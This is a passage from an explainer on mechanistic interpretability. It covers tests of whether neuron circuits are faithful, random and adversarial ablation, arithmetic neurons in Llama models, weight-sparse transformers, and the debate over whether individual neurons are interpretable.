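- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. With the team's tolerance, the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the model's scores should have no statistical relationship to its original scores.
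- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter. The team added random paths to the circuit, measured the effect of removing a connection from them, and required each original connection to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits. The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing 90% of random circuits. To pass either test at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

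The team tested two circuits compiled into small transformers and four that researchers had found by hand in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, predicting B after "A B ... A".

| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than (years) | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
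| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the complement | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The circuits found by hand fall short of the ideal but are clearly better than random. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Both also had surplus connections, since removing about 20% of the IOI circuit and half of the greater-than circuit reduced faithfulness only a little.

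Failing the equivalence test can mean very little, because the test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails just as badly as one that scores 3 below. A pass can also mean little. A circuit passes each of the three ideal tests unless the data show a violation, so using too few prompts makes it easier to pass. In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if the data show that it meets the criterion.

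When Shi and colleagues tested partial necessity with counterfactual replacement values, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Ablating random and worst-case subsets

The usual sufficiency test removes the whole complement at once, so it can miss units whose effects cancel. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference, and two units outside it contribute +5 and −5:

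| Units kept outside the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| $A$ (+5) and $B$ (−5) | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |
| $A$ only | 8 |
| $B$ only | −2 |

If the effects of two units cancel, a circuit with both ablated matches the full model exactly, even though ablating only one changes the result drastically. A search that tries many sets of units could therefore find a circuit that matches the full model only because the ablated units cancel.

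Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore require that *every* subset of the complement be removable. By this rule, $A$ and $B$ both belong in the circuit. This also lets researchers combine circuits safely. Under the usual test, if another prompt needs $A$ but not $B$, merging the two prompts' circuits would keep $A$ and drop $B$, which would break the first prompt.

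The rule was applied to pieces of a model's weight matrices, but it works the same way for neurons. As with a learned mask, each neuron outside the circuit gets a value $m_j$ between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact). Full ablation sets every $m_j$ to 0. Stochastic ablation repeatedly draws the values at random. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the values that change the output most.

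Stochastic ablation would expose the pair above almost immediately, because random values rarely preserve the cancellation. It is much less likely to find a failure that requires a particular combination of neurons. If ten specific neurons have to be present and ten others absent, randomly keeping or ablating each neuron produces that pattern about once in a million tries, whereas an adversary can follow the gradient towards it.

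However, an adversary without restrictions can break even a faithful circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of 200 neurons leaves 458,552 others. If each of these shifts the logit difference by a meaningless 0.001, half of them up and half down, then removing them all changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the logit difference by about 0.3. But an adversary that removes only the neurons that push upwards lowers it by 229.

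Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same pattern for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor the pattern to the noise in each one. If the signs in the example varied randomly between 128 prompts, the largest average drop would be about 16 instead of 229. That is much smaller but still enough to destroy most behaviours, so the number of optimisation steps also matters. In their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model, the KL divergence grew steeply with more steps:

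| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

They call the decomposition somewhat robust when the adversary takes about 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, and add that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. No established number of steps separates a real omission from noise that the adversary has exploited. Random controls help here too, because an experimenter can give the adversary the same number of steps against a random circuit of the same size and compare the damage.

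Neither kind of ablation detects a missing backup. If either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit keeps working whatever happens to the other. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes removing a unit from the circuit running alone, then removing the same unit from the full model. If the damage is greater in the circuit, something outside it was probably compensating in the full model. This check gave preliminary evidence of missing backups in a decomposition for CSS, a web styling language, but not in one for code that uses two Python libraries.

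## Whether the retained neurons can be understood

An ablation search produces a list of neurons, such as "layer 24, neuron 12,439". The list shows which neurons matter for a behaviour but not what each one contributes, so explaining the behaviour takes further experiments on those neurons. Arithmetic is the main test case because researchers can run thousands of similar problems and always know the right answer.

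### From a list to an explanation

Neuron 12,439 belongs to a subtraction circuit in Llama 3 8B that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues described in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). To see what activates the neuron, they first ran prompts like "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 300 and plotted its activation at the equals sign. The activation was high when the result was between 150 and 180.

Next they looked at which tokens the neuron promotes. Neuron $j$ adds $h_j v_j$ to the residual stream, which shifts the logit of token $t$ by about

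$$\Delta z_t \approx h_j\,(v_j \cdot u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of $t$ from the final stream. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, ignores normalisation and anything later blocks do with the contribution. Neuron 12,439 promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, which include the right answer, 158.

Based on these observations, ablating the neuron should lower the model's confidence in 158 but barely affect its answer to 90 − 68. The experimenter has to test both prompts, because if ablation damages both answers, the neuron does something more general than the description suggests.

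The sign of the activation also matters, because a neuron in a gated MLP can have a negative activation, which promotes the tokens that $v_j$ suppresses when the activation is positive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" through negative activations, both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

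Some neurons promote tokens that form no readable pattern. Neuron 10,226 in layer 16 is most active when the numbers in an addition problem are small, but the tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 33. Nikankin and colleagues often saw this in neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers. They think such neurons supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

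### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues had first found a circuit of whole components in Llama 3 8B, with an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic arithmetic operations. It contains every MLP block, but only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division and 20 for multiplication. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP blocks from layer 16 up produce the answer.

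The team then scored each neuron in those later blocks by activation patching. They kept the top 200 per layer (1.4%) and mean-ablated the rest, along with the components outside the circuit. Faithfulness stayed high. Each operation needed its own list of 3,200 neurons, and the overlap between pairs of lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.54.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, which the team calls a heuristic:

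| Neuron | Most active when | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, 9,208 | A sum is in the range from about 240 to 300 | 250 to 259 |
| Layer 31, 2,919 | A sum has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Layer 29, 1,647 | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Layer 30, 8,806 | Both numbers in a subtraction are the same | 0 |

Because each operation has 3,200 neurons, an algorithm assigns the rules. If a rule covers $k$ prompts, the algorithm takes the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active and accepts the rule if it covers at least 60% of them. For rules about the result, the algorithm also considers how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer. By this test, 91% of the neurons follow at least one rule.

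The threshold is easier to meet by chance when the rule is broad. About half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron with random activations would overlap with that rule by about 50%. For broad rules, the label alone is therefore weak evidence, and the ablation results matter more.

When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons assigned to one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because several rules apply to each prompt. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. In another test, ablating the neurons whose rules apply to a particular prompt did far more damage than ablating the same number of neurons with other rules.

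They expected the model to make mistakes on prompts that few neurons' rules cover, but the prompts it got wrong were covered by more neurons' rules, on average, than the prompts it got right. The mistakes instead came on prompts where the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The number of neurons that respond to a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will answer it correctly.

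### Symbols, words and code

If these neurons perform arithmetic, they should also matter when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna and colleagues tested this in three Llama models with symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. For each format and operation, they used 100 correctly answered prompts to rank neurons and another 100 to test them. They selected 2,000 candidates per layer with attribution patching, then reranked them with exact patching. The shared circuit consists of the neurons that ranked in the top $k$ in all three formats.

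The overlap between formats was greatest in lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined in longer lists. The most important neurons are therefore the most general, and lower-ranked ones are more specific to a format. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. When the team kept only the shared neurons in the late MLP blocks, faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction.

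Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

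They conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the shared neurons can produce the right answer in either format. But activations from a successful run already contain that answer, so copying them would correct the output even if the original fault lay earlier, for instance in attention heads that failed to pick out the right numbers from a word problem.

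The neurons' rules were less consistent across formats than their effects. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between pairs of formats. So a label based on symbolic sums is a reasonable first guess about what a neuron does in a word problem, but it still needs checking there.

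### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) produced a much shorter list and a more exact explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sums such as "6+8=" and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August.

They started from directions in the residual stream, which they found with distributed alignment search. This method learns a few directions that carry a chosen quantity, so that copying the stream's values along them from another prompt changes the answer as if that quantity had changed. At the last token, swapping a question's inputs this way worked just before the MLP block of layer 18, but much less well after it. Swapping the answer became reliable only after that block, which suggests that the block combines the inputs.

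If the columns of $R$ are the answer's directions, the share of neuron $j$'s output vector that lies along them is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\|R^\top v_j\|}{\|v_j\|}.$$

Feucht and colleagues kept the 28 neurons with a score above 0.4, a cut-off they chose by eye. These are 0.2% of the layer. They then zero-ablated either these neurons or all the others in layer 18, with the rest of the model running normally:

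| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. The output vectors of neurons with the same period act mainly in one plane of the residual stream. Multiplied by their activations and added together, they form an arrow that points at an angle of roughly

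$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi (a+b)}{T}.$$

For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrow for period 20 should point at 36°, the one for period 10 at 72° and the one for period 5 at 144°. Long periods give the approximate size of the sum, and short ones separate neighbouring numbers. From 22 to 23, the arrow for period 100 turns 3.6°, while the one for period 2 turns 180°.

This explanation predicts that zeroing the period-2 neurons will make the model confuse neighbouring numbers. There are only two such neurons, and zeroing them did move probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

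If the model uses ordinary addition, it should also compute 8 + 6 = 14 before answering "February" to "six months after August", whereas moving around a circle of twelve months would never involve 14. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from month questions into addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Even for month questions that the model answered incorrectly, this revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

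The list of 28 is probably incomplete. With only those neurons left in layer 18, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. Rewording a question could also change the results a lot. When the hours task was reworded to be about a flight, accuracy was 39.5% in the intact model, 20.3% with only the 28 neurons kept and 23.0% with them removed.

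Which neurons are retained also depends on the selection method. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by attribution score on the same kinds of prompts. Their top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28 neurons. For weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues consider relevant to that task.

The same neuron can fit both accounts of arithmetic. For instance, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 follows a digit rule and has a period of 10. The accounts differ on whether the rules form a coherent algorithm. Feucht and colleagues have better evidence for the step they studied, because they can predict how the neurons' outputs combine. But they explain only addition in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues cover four operations and 16 layers.

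### How the protocol changes what there is to explain

The number of neurons retained largely determines how closely researchers can study each one. At ten minutes per neuron, studying 28 takes less than five hours, while studying 3,200 takes more than 13 weeks of full-time work. Researchers have to rely on automatic labels when the list is long, but a short list may leave out neurons that matter only for some inputs, such as large sums.

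A short list can also leave out backup neurons. For example, someone who had studied only the layer 14 neuron from the "an" group could describe its role correctly but wrongly predict that removing it would matter.

The replacement value affects which roles appear in the explanation. Suppose three neurons are active on "6+8=". One is at 5 on every arithmetic prompt and signals that a number comes next. Another is at 3 on every addition prompt and 0 for other operations. The last is at 2 when a sum ends in 4, which happens in a tenth of addition prompts, and is 0 otherwise. If the four operations are equally common, ablation lowers the activations by these amounts:

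| Neuron's role | Zero ablation | Mean over all four operations | Mean over addition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number comes next | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The operation is addition | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
| The sum ends in 4 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.8 |

If ablated neurons are set to their mean over addition prompts, the circuit needs only the neuron for the last digit. The resulting explanation may be correct, but it leaves out why the model adds instead of subtracting and why it produces a number at all. Zero ablation also retains the two neurons responsible for those behaviors, but the list is longer and may include neurons active on nearly any text. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four operations, so their ablation removes information about the operator but preserves what all arithmetic prompts have in common.

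### Models trained to have readable circuits

Another approach is to change the model so its circuits are easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. During training they set all but the largest weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and studied simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

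Gao and colleagues found the circuits by learning a mask over neurons and individual coordinates of the attention blocks and the residual stream. In the forward pass, each unit is either left intact or fixed at its average over the training data. The backward pass uses a smooth approximation so that the mask has a gradient. They compared circuits at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. Circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar general performance. However, a weight-sparse model needs to be larger to perform as well as an ordinary one.

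Jacob Drori replicated the method and objected that such circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful". Pruning selects circuits that do the task well when everything else is held at its average, so it can find units that work together under those conditions even if the intact model does the task another way. Sparse weights don't rule this out, since the effects of ablated units can still cancel. Testing the circuit with random or adversarial subsets of the other units restored would be a more direct check.

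*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) answers part of the objection by looking at how neurons respond to ordinary code. In the string-closing circuit, neuron 863 responds to double quotes and neuron 2,790 to single quotes, which fits their supposed role. In one of Drori's weight-sparse models, a neuron responds to verbs of speech and is most negative on "is" and "are". These neurons appear to have meaningful roles outside the pruned circuits, but this doesn't show that the full model relies on the same connections as the circuits.

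*Sparse Transformer* limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, and gives a circuit that reads almost like a short program. The prompt describes a hungry character who goes looking for something to do, and the model predicts "eat". Early neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", or track the character's name and hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". The direction of the change fits the explanation, but a test at such an extreme value gives little evidence about how the neuron works in its normal range.

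### Whether ordinary neurons are clear enough

Researchers turned to sparse features and special architectures because many neurons seemed impossible to describe. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. When raters scored how well they could explain neurons in a small language model from 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

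In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this picture was largely wrong. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He thinks much of what looks polysemantic comes from a neuron extending to related things as it learns. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

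Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. For example, the history of the "iy" neuron makes its combination understandable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this by testing predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Because they selected neurons by activation strength and didn't search for a set that gave a good result, accidental cancellation is a less likely explanation here than for a learned mask.

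AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about ships from a random one. A harder test replaced an ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. Where activations were strong, the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

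The sparsity result looks weaker in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use mixtures of experts, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, and the *number* of neurons kept rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models may therefore leave a person more neurons to study, even if a smaller share of them is active.

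Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Neurons could still be polysemantic, because a neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another would pass this test. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

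Someone studying a circuit can work with neurons that have more than one meaning. To explain addition, they only need to know what a neuron does on addition prompts, even if it has another role in poetry. The other role matters when someone wants to edit the neuron or predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the two Goodfire pieces, points out that predicting such behaviour was one of the original reasons for the field. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those cases.

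An incomplete description of a neuron is good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they promote, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.
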